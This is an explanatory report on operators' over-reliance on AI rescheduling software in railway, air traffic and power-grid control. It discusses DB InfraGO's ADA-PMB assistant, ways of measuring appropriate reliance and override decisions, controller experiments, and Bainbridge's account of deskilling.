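# Over-reliance on AI decision support: automated rescheduling, operator dependence and interfaces that preserve human judgement

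## Rescheduling systems and the people who supervise them

Decision support software analyses a situation and offers options or a recommendation, but formally leaves the decision to a person. Railways, airlines, air traffic control centres and power grids increasingly use it for rescheduling, which means changing a running timetable, route, crew or grid plan after a disturbance. The operator is the person responsible for the running system, such as a train dispatcher, signaller, air traffic controller or grid engineer. Operators over-rely on the software when they follow it even though they could and should have known better, or when they depend on it so much that they can no longer act without it. How easily this happens depends on the work and on how much of it the software does.

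### The work in the control room

When a train breaks down or runs late, someone has to decide what the trains around it do next. On the German network, two jobs share that decision. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025), named after the Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that manages the tracks, describes them as the signal setter and the train dispatcher. The signal setter handles safety-related operation in a small, clearly bounded area. The dispatcher watches a corridor or a larger network and coordinates the signal setters, usually by telephone. When there is a conflict, the dispatcher can hold a train, let another overtake it, or send it over a different track. A conflict arises when two trains need the same piece of track at the same time, a train has drifted from its schedule, a closed section lies on a train's path, or two journeys depend on the same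 vehicle or crew.

Power grids and air traffic present the same kind of problem. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, compares all three with the help of companies that run them. When a power line fails, the current shifts to the remaining lines and may overload some of them. The grid engineer can connect parts of the grid differently, change what power stations generate, limit consumption or draw on batteries. Engineers mostly search for a remedy by hand, relying on experience and testing each idea in a simulation. They have to choose one before what Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in fifteen minutes and a power station needs ten minutes to change its output, the engineer has five minutes to decide.

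In air traffic control, the comparable decision is often how to divide the airspace into sectors. When an in-flight emergency, a storm or a controller's illness disrupts the arrangement, a supervisor decides whether to split or merge sectors. The information needed is scattered across several platforms, and the supervisor has no integrated decision support.

Much of the difficulty of rescheduling comes from the way a local change spreads. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, more than 40,000 trains run on the German network every day, and a single disruption can set off a cascade of further changes. On a busy line the timetable has little slack, so a train that waits two minutes at a junction passes on part of its delay to the next one. Each pair of trains competing for a piece of track can go in either order,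 so twenty such pairs allow over a million combinations. Most of these are bad, but nothing identifies the bad ones in advance, and operators may have only minutes to decide. The aims also conflict. Keeping one train on time can delay another, and in air traffic control, increasing a sector's capacity can add to the workload of the controller who must keep its aircraft apart. No calculation settles how much one aim should count against another, so a person has to choose.

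### Two trains on a time-distance graph

Planners and dispatchers draw train movements on a time-distance graph. In one common layout, time runs from left to right and the stations along the line are listed up the side. A moving train appears as a sloping line, steeper the faster it runs, and a waiting train as a flat one. Two trains running towards each other appear as one rising and one falling line, and the trains meet where the lines cross. The crossing is harmless on double track or in a station with a second platform track, but on single track it is a conflict. The usual remedy is to hold one train, which gives its line a flat stretch and moves the crossing to a place with two tracks.

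Suppose a late express and a punctual regional train approach the same single-track section from opposite ends. If the express goes first, the regional train is delayed by 5 minutes. If the regional train goes first, the express is delayed by a further 8. Software that minimises total delay sends the express first. But the regional train connects with the last bus of the evening, which its passengers miss if the train is 4 or more minutes late, and the software has no data on the bus. A dispatcher who knows the line might hold the express instead, accepting 3 more minutes of total delay so that the regional passengers catch their bus.

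The conflict is real, the arithmetic is correct, and the recommended plan is the better one by the software's built-in measure. The problem is that this measure leaves out relevant factors, and identifying them takes knowledge from outside the software.

### How the software works out a plan

Rescheduling software predicts where conflicts will arise, generates alternative plans, scores them against an objective, and recommends the best plan or carries it out. Systems differ mostly in the middle steps. Many use heuristics, rules of thumb that resolve conflicts between two trains at a time, in order of time or severity. This is fast, but each solution can create another conflict, and it is hard to tell how far the result falls short of the best available plan. Machine learning can also produce good plans, but Zieger and Richta object that nobody can easily explain why the algorithm chose them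 or prove that they are optimal. This matters to DB InfraGO legally as well as technically, because the company is not allowed to favour one train operating company over another.

DB InfraGO's assistant for dispatchers, ADA-PMB, is therefore based on mathematical optimisation. (The name abbreviates a German phrase for automatic dispatching assistance.) Each run starts with a snapshot of the timetable, track layout, closures, train positions and routes already set. The program considers only one area and a limited period, often the next 20 minutes but longer on single-track lines where passing stations are far apart. It lists the possible routes and speed profiles for each train. A commercial solver then chooses a route and speed profile for every train, and the order of trains on each section, subject to running times, scheduled stops and safety rules. Put simply, it minimises the sum of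 each train's delay at passenger stops multiplied by the train's priority weight.

The solver has 60 seconds to find a plan. The program gives it hints: parts of the previous solution that may still hold and, for trains where none do, speed profiles predicted by machine learning. The solver can ignore these hints, so machine learning speeds up the search without determining the result. The solver also maintains a lower bound, a total delay that no plan in the model can go below. If the best plan has 100 minutes of delay and the bound is 92, the gap is 8 per cent. ADA-PMB passes on only plans with a gap of at most 10 per cent. Before a plan reaches the dispatcher, a final step compares it with the current situation, because trains have moved and signal setters may have set new routes while the solver was running.

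This guarantee is stronger than most rules of thumb can offer, but it covers only the objective as written. In the two-train case, sending the express first is provably optimal, yet the regional train's passengers still miss their bus. Setting priorities partly solves this. If a minute of regional delay counts for more than 1.6 minutes of express delay (8 divided by 5), the software sends the regional train first. But it will then do so whenever these trains meet with the same possible delays, even at noon, when another bus leaves in ten minutes.

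The example is plausible. Zieger and Richta describe an objective made up of delays and train priorities, with no term for onward connections. In the present system, too, the train companies' control centres do not always manage to secure connections by agreement among themselves, according to Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn (2026), a German task force on rail reliability. Other objectives are available. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) contrasts ADA-PMB, which aims at punctuality across the network, with KI Dispo, a tool for train companies' dispatchers that aims at punctuality for passengers.

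Computing time also forces designers to divide the network into areas, each with its own optimisation. Zieger and Richta illustrate a problem this can cause with three trains on a time-distance graph. In the first area, the best plan lets one train overtake another. If the program for the second area still uses the old forecast, it makes an oncoming train wait for both in the wrong order and leave the area much later than necessary. Exchanging results between the areas removes the long wait. But the runs finish at different times, so the plans may need several rounds to settle, and a dispatcher near the boundary could see advice change for reasons outside the area on the screen.

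### Which parts of the work to automate

A level of automation describes how much of a function the machine performs. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed assessing that level separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. On a single scale from manual to automatic, a system that works out a complete plan but leaves every action to people might get the same middle rating as one that sets every route but does no planning, although the two leave operators with quite different jobs.

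In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson applied the four functions to British signalling in preparation for a simulator experiment with expert signallers. They distinguished three ways of working at a modern screen-based workstation. In manual operation, the signaller sets the route for every train. With auto-routes, the signaller fixes a path in advance and any train arriving at its start follows it. To send a train along another path, the signaller must cancel the auto-route and set a new one. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the planned timetable of all trains in its area to set each train's route as it arrives. When trains compete for track, ARS compares their positions and delays and resolves the conflict itself.

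| Task | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate and identify trains | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Recognise an arriving train | Signaller | Machine | Machine |
| Check its route, timing and conflicts | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Decide the route | Signaller | Signaller | Machine |
| Check that the route is safe | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Decide when to set the route, and set it | Signaller | Machine | Machine |

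The machine does the safety check in every column because of interlocking, equipment that prevents a signaller from setting conflicting routes. Mechanical interlocking dates from the nineteenth century. On an interlocked railway, a bad rescheduling decision therefore normally causes delays and missed connections and is unlikely to cause a collision.

Auto-routes automate much of the action but almost none of the thinking. ARS automates both, leaving the signaller to monitor and intervene. If ARS scored the two-train case by total delay, it would set the route for the express, and a signaller who knew about the bus would have to notice in time to prevent it. ADA-PMB gathers and analyses information about as thoroughly as ARS and recommends a single option, but does not carry it out.

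Railway companies are exploring two broad arrangements for AI rescheduling, according to Mussi and colleagues. In the first, the AI monitors trains and tracks, detects problems, decides how to respond and carries out its decisions. Supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as priorities, delay thresholds or the algorithm that recalculates the plan. In the second, the operator and the AI both monitor the traffic and decide together, going back and forth. The AI helps the operator explore alternative plans or checks a plan the operator proposes, and the operator checks the AI's plans against information the AI lacks.

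The two arrangements would handle the bus differently. In the first, a supervisor could raise the weight given to regional trains, which would change a policy and perhaps a hundred other decisions. In the second, the dispatcher could propose sending the regional train first, learn that this would delay the express by 8 minutes, and decide that the bus justifies the delay tonight. Air traffic planners also use levels between these two, including "management by consent", in which the AI acts once a person has approved. The choice is also open in power grids, where assistants are still rare, although the Dutch grid operator TenneT has built one called GridOptions.

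ADA-PMB fits neither arrangement cleanly. A person makes the decision, but by taking or leaving a finished recommendation and not by exploring alternatives.

### What is in use and what is on trial

ADA-PMB is the best-documented case of such a system in daily operation. DB InfraGO started the first pilot in 2020 on Berlin's S-Bahn urban railway, where all trains run at the same speeds. A pilot on the line from Frankfurt to Hanau, where long-distance, regional and freight trains share the tracks, followed in November 2022. Pilots around Stuttgart, Munich and elsewhere came later. Zieger and Richta counted six active areas in 2025, the busiest with 2,200 train journeys a day.

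For now, the recommendations appear in a window beside the central control system. Each one lists the trains, the place and the time left to act. The dispatcher reads it, looks up the trains in the main system and, if the advice seems reasonable, telephones the signal setter. Zieger and Richta concede that this procedure leaves recommendations unused, especially when stress is high and there are many conflicts, which are the situations DB InfraGO wanted the assistant for.

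Dispatchers followed about 70 per cent of ADA-PMB's recommendations about merging trains around Frankfurt (7,183 followed and 3,048 not), according to Richta (2025). Trains that ran as ADA-PMB had suggested gained an estimated 100 seconds against the timetable on average, though the effect varied widely between locations and was weak at Frankfurt's main station. The task force gives a more cautious figure of up to 100 seconds.

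Neither number is a good measure of the dispatchers' judgement. Dispatchers are counted as following the advice even if they would have chosen the same order anyway, and as declining it even if they had no time to pick up the telephone. The time saving may also be misleading, because dispatchers chose which recommendations to carry out and may have chosen the easy ones.

DB InfraGO intends to remove the telephone call between the dispatcher and the signal setter. In the planned version, a warning symbol in the main control system marks a conflict, and clicking it opens the recommendation and its effects. The dispatcher can accept or reject the recommendation. If accepted, it goes to the signal setter, who has the same choice. The two need to talk only if they disagree. The integration had to wait for a new nationwide control system, which went live in July 2025 (Soland, 2025, *DB InfraGo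 completes IT system migration*).

In March 2026 the task force noted that German dispatching still used no AI outside pilots. It called for at least ten pilot lines during 2026, a link to the control system by early 2027, and a staged roll-out after that. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* gives the end of 2027 for the link, so the date is not quite firm.

Some recommendations already bypass the dispatcher. Parts of the line between Munich and Lindau, where the pilot began in March 2025, have no dispatcher watching them, and signal setters there use ADA-PMB directly. The task force wants signal setters elsewhere to have the recommendations too. On such lines, one person whose main duty is safe local operation has to weigh a plan drawn up for a much wider area. Deutsche Bahn's *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo* (2024) lists a loss of expertise through demographic change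 and a shortage of skilled staff among the difficulties of dispatching. An assistant can ease that shortage, but people need the same expertise to check its recommendations.

Deutsche Bahn also has a separate tool for its S-Bahn networks, which it has tested in Stuttgart and is introducing in the Rhine-Main region and Munich. The company's *Artificial intelligence at DB* gives an example similar to the invented one above: a school class boards slowly, its train reaches a single-track section at the same time as another, and the tool calculates which should go first. Dispatchers can then fast-forward through the predicted traffic before they decide, so they have more to judge than the recommendation itself. They would see a missed bus, though, only if the simulation included buses.

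Elsewhere in Europe, the systems are mostly demonstrations. FP1 MOTIONAL's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026) collects 26 of them from a European research project. One Swedish system estimates running times with deep learning, then uses optimisation to adjust where trains pass each other on single track. A traffic controller used it in real time on the line between Alvesta and Kalmar. Its developers report that it relieves controllers of tiresome small updates. They add that the handling of its proposals can be automated, which would mean the system carried out changes instead of only recommending them.

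Two other trials in the collection measured the effect on operators. The Swedish transport administration, Trafikverket, had four dispatchers work through two-hour simulated disruptions, each completing one scenario with a new decision support system and one without. The researchers report lower workload and better performance with the system, which is encouraging, but only four people took part. The Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail tested seven teams, totalling 28 operators, in a simulator that linked traffic management software to automatically driven trains. The workload of the traffic controllers and network controllers rose, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch with existing working processes and the limited decision support in the software. Both trials recorded workload and operators' attitudes to the system, but the researchers do not report how operators in either trial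 responded when the system's advice was wrong.

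## What counts as over-reliance

Dispatchers around Frankfurt followed 70 per cent of ADA-PMB's recommendations. That may have been too many, too few or about right, depending on which recommendations were wrong and whether the dispatchers could have noticed.

### Reliance, trust and related terms

Reliance is acting on a system's output. It is a behaviour that an observer can see, such as when a train dispatcher reads that the express should go first and telephones the signal setter to arrange it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain. The two often go together, but not always. A dispatcher with ten conflicts on the screen may follow advice she distrusts because she has no time to work out her own plan. Another may trust the software but reject a plan because he knows it would make passengers miss the last bus.

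High trust ratings from operators in a questionnaire are poor evidence of over-reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time and reducing their workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people relied on the right advice.

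Following bad advice is over-reliance, in the sense introduced earlier, only if the operator could and should have known better. Many experimenters use a simpler definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The difference matters in a control room. Suppose the bus company brings the last departure forward and tells nobody. A dispatcher who follows the plan and sends the express first makes an error, but she had no way of knowing the plan was bad, and the remedy is better data. If she could have found out by telephoning the bus company but had six more urgent conflicts to deal with, she could have known better, but it is hard to argue that she should have. Ibrahim and colleagues' own example, in which a programmer accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to do otherwise, is closer to the fuller definition.

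Automation bias and complacency help to explain over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. A dispatcher who regularly has the bus timetable open and still sends the express first shows automation bias. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A dispatcher who stopped opening the bus timetable after fifty good recommendations may be complacent, depending on how reliable the software is. He checks far too little if one recommendation in ten is bad, but if only one in 100,000 is bad, his time is probably better spent on other work. Complacency can go unnoticed for months, because an unchecked recommendation that happens to be right causes no error.

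Operators or their organisation are dependent on a system when they can no longer do the work acceptably without it. Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar distinction between over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and overdependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own judgement and learning. Either can occur without the other. A dispatcher can follow a bad recommendation on her first day with the software, before she depends on it. Control-room staff who catch every bad recommendation may still be unable to handle the evening peak when the software is down.

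Dependence becomes over-reliance when people still need the ability they have lost, either to check the system or to stand in for it. Signallers at a busy junction could not handle normal traffic without interlocking, but hardly anyone would say that they over-rely on it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the similar loss of mental arithmetic to calculators causes less concern because the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. Interlocking meets the first two conditions. Its errors would be very harmful, but engineers design it so that most failures stop the trains. Rescheduling software differs because its plans can be wrong in ways that only an operator would spot, and the skill it replaces is a large part of the dispatcher's job.

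### Why the acceptance rate proves nothing

An operator can follow or override a recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong. This gives four cases.

| | Operator follows it | Operator overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, if the operator could and should have known better | Appropriate override |

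"Wrong" has to mean that a clearly better plan was available by the railway's standards, not just by the software's own measure. If only the software's measure counted, the plan that strands the regional passengers would count as right.

The acceptance rate combines the two cases in the "follows" column, so it mixes good decisions with bad ones. Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and accepts 90. Suppose also that overriding a wrong recommendation leads to a right plan and overriding a right one leads to a wrong plan. With the same 90 per cent acceptance rate, the operator could make no errors by overriding the 10 wrong recommendations, or 20 errors by overriding 10 right ones and accepting all 10 wrong ones.

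What the operator would have done without the advice also matters. Suppose a dispatcher writes down her own choice before she sees each of 100 recommendations. In 72 cases she has already chosen what the software recommends. In 20 she is wrong and the software is right, and she changes her mind in 15 of them. In the remaining 8 she is right and the software is wrong, and she keeps her own choice in 6. Her acceptance rate is 89 per cent (72 + 15 + 2), but the advice changed her choice in only 17 cases. Researchers therefore use two narrower measures, which Raees and Papangelis describe. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts with a wrong answer switches to right advice, here 15 of 20 cases. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts with a right answer keeps it when the advice is wrong, here 6 of 8.

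These measures leave out cases in which both the person and the software are wrong from the start. The example has 2 such cases among the 72 agreements. Experimenters who use the simple definition count them as over-reliance. Although the dispatcher had already made the mistake, the advice may still have had an effect, because she might have looked at her plan again without a recommendation that agreed with her.

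Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded people's own decisions before showing them the AI's advice. But the same number recruited lay people rather than specialists or regular users of AI, so there is much less evidence about professionals than the number of experiments suggests. Recording decisions first is also harder in a control room than in a laboratory, because busy dispatchers would have to write down a plan before seeing the software's, which changes their job.

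### When it pays to override

A good operator does not override a recommendation merely because it might be wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, given what the operator knows. Let *G* be the gain from correcting it if it is wrong, and *L* the loss from overriding it if it is right. Overriding pays when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*,

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

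If the gain from overriding a wrong recommendation equals the loss from overriding a right one, the operator should override only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If the gain is nine times the loss, any chance above 10 per cent that the recommendation is wrong is enough. For example, stranding passengers overnight because they missed the last bus is much worse than needlessly delaying an express for a few minutes, so a dispatcher's fairly weak suspicion that the recommendation is wrong justifies holding the express.

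The words "given what the operator knows" matter because that knowledge can change the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong overall, and a tight connection to a last bus is present in 60 per cent of the wrong cases but only 2 per cent of the right ones. Among 1,000 recommendations, the dispatcher will see such a connection in 60 wrong cases and 18 right ones. When she sees one, the chance that the advice is wrong is therefore 60 out of 78, or about 77 per cent. That figure is more relevant to her decision than the software's overall accuracy of 90 per cent.

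The same condition explains why some operators improve on the software's decisions and others make them worse. The comparison below covers three ways of handling 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong, under the same assumptions as before.

| | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overridden | Acceptance rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| Operator A | 8 | 7 | 85% | 2 + 7 = 9 |
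| Operator B | 5 | 12 | 83% | 5 + 12 = 17 |

Operators A and B accept recommendations at almost the same rate, but B makes nearly twice as many errors. If a wrong override and a wrong acceptance do equal harm, overriding improves results only when more than half of the overrides are justified. Of A's 15 overrides, 8 were justified (53 per cent), just above that threshold. Of B's 17 overrides, 5 were justified (29 per cent), so B would do better to accept every recommendation.

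The verdict on B depends on the stakes. If correcting a wrong plan gains three times as much as spoiling a right one loses, the threshold falls to 25 per cent and B's overrides become worthwhile on balance. The verdict on A assumes that every justified override finds a right plan. Because rescheduling problems are hard, an operator may see that a plan is bad without finding a good one in time. If A finds a right plan in only 4 of the 8 cases, the errors rise from 9 to 13, and A would also do better to accept everything. *G* therefore depends partly on the chance of finding a better plan.

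### Telling an operator's eye from an operator's caution

A and B differ in how well they tell flawed recommendations from sound ones and in how much suspicion they need before they override a recommendation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures each difference with a separate number. Here the signal is a flawed recommendation.

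The theory assumes that each recommendation leaves the operator with some degree of suspicion. Flawed recommendations arouse more suspicion on average, but some look fine, and some good ones look odd. The operator overrides a recommendation when suspicion passes a certain level. In the standard version, suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for both flawed and good recommendations, with the same spread.

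Overriding a flawed recommendation is a hit, and overriding a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate *H* is the share of flawed recommendations that the operator overrides, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. Then:

- Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
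- Criterion: *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the difference between the operator's average suspicion of flawed advice and of sound advice, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the operator cannot tell the two apart. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the operator overrides the advice, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive criterion means that this level is above the midpoint, so the operator leans towards accepting advice.

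Operator A has a hit rate of 8/10 and a false-alarm rate of 7/90, or 0.078. The *z* values are 0.84 and −1.42, so *d′* is about 2.26 and *c* about 0.29. Operator B has a hit rate of 5/10 and a false-alarm rate of 12/90, or 0.133. The *z* values are 0 and −1.11, so *d′* is about 1.11 and *c* about 0.56. B is worse at spotting flaws and somewhat more inclined to accept. The raw counts alone would not have shown that B's extra false alarms come from poor discrimination rather than a greater tendency to reject.

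It is tempting to read a positive criterion as a sign of over-reliance. That would be a mistake, because the best criterion depends on how common flawed advice is and on what is at stake. If *q* is the share of recommendations that are flawed, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

*c\** = ln[(1 − *q*) × *L* / (*q* × *G*)] / *d′*.

With 10 per cent flawed advice and equal stakes, the best criterion for A is about 0.97, far stricter than the actual 0.29. At 0.97, A would catch fewer flawed plans, between five and six of the 10, but would override fewer than two sound ones, and the expected number of errors would fall from 9 to about 6. B's best criterion is about 1.98, which means accepting almost everything, and B would still make 9.7 errors on average, barely fewer than with no checking. Both operators therefore override too readily. But if correcting a flawed plan gains nine times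 as much as a needless override loses, the best criterion is zero for both, and the same behaviour counts as accepting too readily.

These calculations are more precise than data from any real control room could justify. Ten flawed recommendations are a small sample, so an operator who catches 8 of them might catch anywhere from under half to nearly all in the long run. Also, in live traffic nobody knows for certain which recommendations were flawed, because only one plan is carried out.

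### Deferring to a system that is better on average

Operator B does best by accepting nearly every recommendation, yet under the simple definition, which counts each accepted wrong recommendation as over-reliance, B over-relies ten times. Under the fuller definition, B does not over-rely by deferring, as long as B cannot distinguish the flawed cases any better. But training or a better display might make B as good as A at spotting them, and the employer could then be at fault for leaving B to defer.

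Experiments suggest that B's situation is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference in average performance divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone by 0.23.

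The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, who used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55, the AI 73 and the combination 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the bird classifiers resemble A in the earlier example and the review readers resemble B, but the meta-analysis does not test this hypothesis directly.

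The pooled results don't establish that a dispatcher should defer whenever the software does better on average. Most come from tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of answers, and the participants include crowdworkers and students as well as doctors. The results also vary greatly between experiments. A dispatcher may know about a bus that the software has no data on, so their judgements can complement each other more than those of a person and an AI reading the same hotel review. The AI systems in the pooled experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Better systems would put more people in the position of the review readers, at least on tasks where the person and the AI see the same information.

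*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and qualifies their pessimistic average. Most of the studies gave participants little opportunity to learn, for instance because they didn't tell participants whether their answers were right. Combined performance was somewhat better in the studies that gave such feedback, though the evidence is tentative. In studies that provided explanations, people and AI together did better than either alone when participants also received feedback, and worse when they did not. Because the studies differed in many other ways, experiments that vary the feedback itself are needed to show whether it caused these differences.

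If feedback is the cause, rescheduling is an unfavourable setting, because a dispatcher who overrides the software never sees how the traffic would have run under the rejected plan. A simulator could replay the situation both ways. Without such a comparison, an operator could spend years overriding recommendations at B's level without knowing it.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

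Under-reliance means rejecting advice that the operator should have accepted. A possible example comes from air traffic control. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reported an experiment with 16 professional controllers at the Shannon centre in Ireland, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) later described it in full. The controllers first resolved simulated conflicts between aircraft by hand. Some weeks later they met the same conflicts again, with the scenes rotated and the entry and exit points renamed to hide the repetition, and a supposed automated aid recommended a solution.

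The 16 recommendations each controller received all came from people, not an algorithm. Eight repeated the controller's own earlier solutions, and eight came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster, but still rejected about a quarter of them.

Westin's thesis gives the better figure for how often controllers rejected replays of their own solutions, 25 per cent, though the exact rate is slightly uncertain. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 rejections out of 256 replays, or 23.8 per cent, but 256 is the number of all recommendations in the experiment. The 16 controllers had 8 replays each, which makes 128.

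A follow-up study found only limited evidence that prejudice against automation explains why controllers sometimes reject their own solutions when a machine proposes them. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested 14 Swedish controllers in 2015. They told five experienced controllers that the advice came from a colleague in some runs and from automation in others. These controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer.

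Inconsistency is a more plausible explanation. All 14 controllers solved one conflict four times by hand. They were fairly consistent in general approach, such as whether to steer an aircraft in front of another or behind it. Across the complete set of studies, however, Westin found controllers inconsistent in details such as the direction and size of a turn. A controller who turns an aircraft left one week and right the next may reject the left turn without considering who proposed it.

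Whether these rejections are under-reliance depends on the loss *L*. Several solutions to the same conflict may be equally safe. If the controller rejects one good solution and carries out another, *L* is close to zero, and the only harm is the time it takes. The rejections are a real problem only if the substitutes were worse or came later, and a count of rejections doesn't measure either. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that controllers distrust good advice.

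The follow-up is more troubling as evidence about acceptance. Two participants agreed that they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with. One said they "had no reason to distrust them", which was true, because the researchers had told all the participants that every recommendation would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. An acceptance rate of 95 per cent under those conditions shows neither over-reliance nor good judgement, since the controllers never had a dangerous recommendation to catch.

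Westin concludes from the Shannon result that operators are more likely to accept advice from a system that imitates their style, whether or not the advice is good. A manufacturer could therefore raise the acceptance rate without improving the plans.

### Plans that operators follow in part

The table of four cases does not cover an operator who changes a recommendation before using it. A grid engineer might adopt two of three proposed switching actions, and a dispatcher might hold the train that the software suggests but for a shorter time. For numerical advice, researchers measure the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. If a dispatcher intends to hold a train for 6 minutes, the software recommends 2 and she settles on 3, the weight is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. The weight measures how much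 she relied on the software but not whether she was right to do so.

The same problem is worse in research on language-model assistants, because people copy some sentences, rewrite others and ask follow-up questions. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the output remains in the final text, how reliance changes over a conversation, and how often users check what they are told. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried the first measure with 47 people who wrote about a short story, with and without AI suggestions. They compared the wording, structure and sentiment of participants' answers with those of the suggestions, and found more overlap when participants had seen a complete AI answer.

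Welzel and Vincent call this adoption and rightly distinguish it from over-reliance. They had checked the suggestions and removed anything misleading, so their participants, like the Swedish controllers, had no wrong suggestions to reject. A similar measure for rescheduling would show how much of a plan the dispatcher kept. It could identify control rooms where nobody ever amends a plan, which might deserve a closer look. But dispatchers also leave good plans unchanged.

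To measure over-reliance itself, researchers have to give operators flawed recommendations and record what they do. Planting errors is one of the methods Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, and it is safe in a simulator, but the error rate is hard to choose. If only one recommendation in a hundred is flawed, operators must work through thousands before the researchers have enough cases to count. If the researchers make half of them flawed to save time, sensible operators become much more suspicious, as follows from the formula for the best criterion, and their behaviour in the simulator is a poor guide to how they would act on a normal shift.

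### Reliance that people would endorse

All these measures compare decisions with right answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude language models to behave, instead treats reliance on the assistant as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Somebody who needs a working script for a single afternoon may be glad never to learn how to write one. A programming student who hands over the same task probably would not endorse doing so, even if the script is flawless.

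The constitution is about general-purpose assistants, not control rooms, but the standard can be tried out there. A dispatcher who accepts every recommendation from software that is wrong once in a thousand times has excellent accuracy. But if someone asked her on a quiet day whether she wanted to become unable to run the line herself, she might object strongly. In a storm, with twelve conflicts open, another dispatcher lets the software handle the minor ones and accepts a bad plan among them. Measured by accuracy, that is an error, but she might reasonably still think afterwards that it was the right way to use her attention.

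Endorsement also has weaknesses. It depends on what people believe about the system. The Swedish controllers would presumably have endorsed accepting everything, given what the researchers had told them. Endorsement is hard to measure, since a person who has lost a skill may no longer notice what is missing. A private user who gives up a skill mostly bears the consequences alone, but passengers, colleagues and the railway company all rely on a dispatcher's skill, and her endorsement does not show that they would agree.

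The accuracy standard, with the stakes included, is therefore the better test of a single decision. Endorsement is more useful for judging dependence, which may build up over years even when each decision is reasonable. A railway would ask managers as well as dispatchers, preferably before introducing the software, which parts of the work they would accept no longer being able to do by hand, knowing how often the system is wrong or unavailable.

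## How operators lose skill when routine decisions are automated

Experienced dispatchers may forget how to do work that software has taken over, which researchers call deskilling or skill decay. Newcomers who join after the software arrives may never learn the work (never-skilling). Experienced dispatchers can probably recover their skills with some practice, but newcomers would have to learn them from the beginning.

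The participants in the studies below were pilots, doctors, programmers and students. None of the studies followed dispatchers, signallers or air traffic controllers through years of automated rescheduling, so applying the results to a control room is an inference.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist, calls a result ironic when it is the opposite of what one would expect. Her central argument has five steps:

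1. Designers automate the work they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest.
2. The rest consists mostly of watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.
3. Taking over requires practised skill, knowledge of how the process behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. Operators gain and keep all of these by controlling the process themselves.
5. Automation ends that regular control, so it takes away the preparation for the work it leaves behind.

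In Bainbridge's comparison, an experienced operator brings a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching the plant may perform like the inexperienced operator, and will find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than they do in normal operation.

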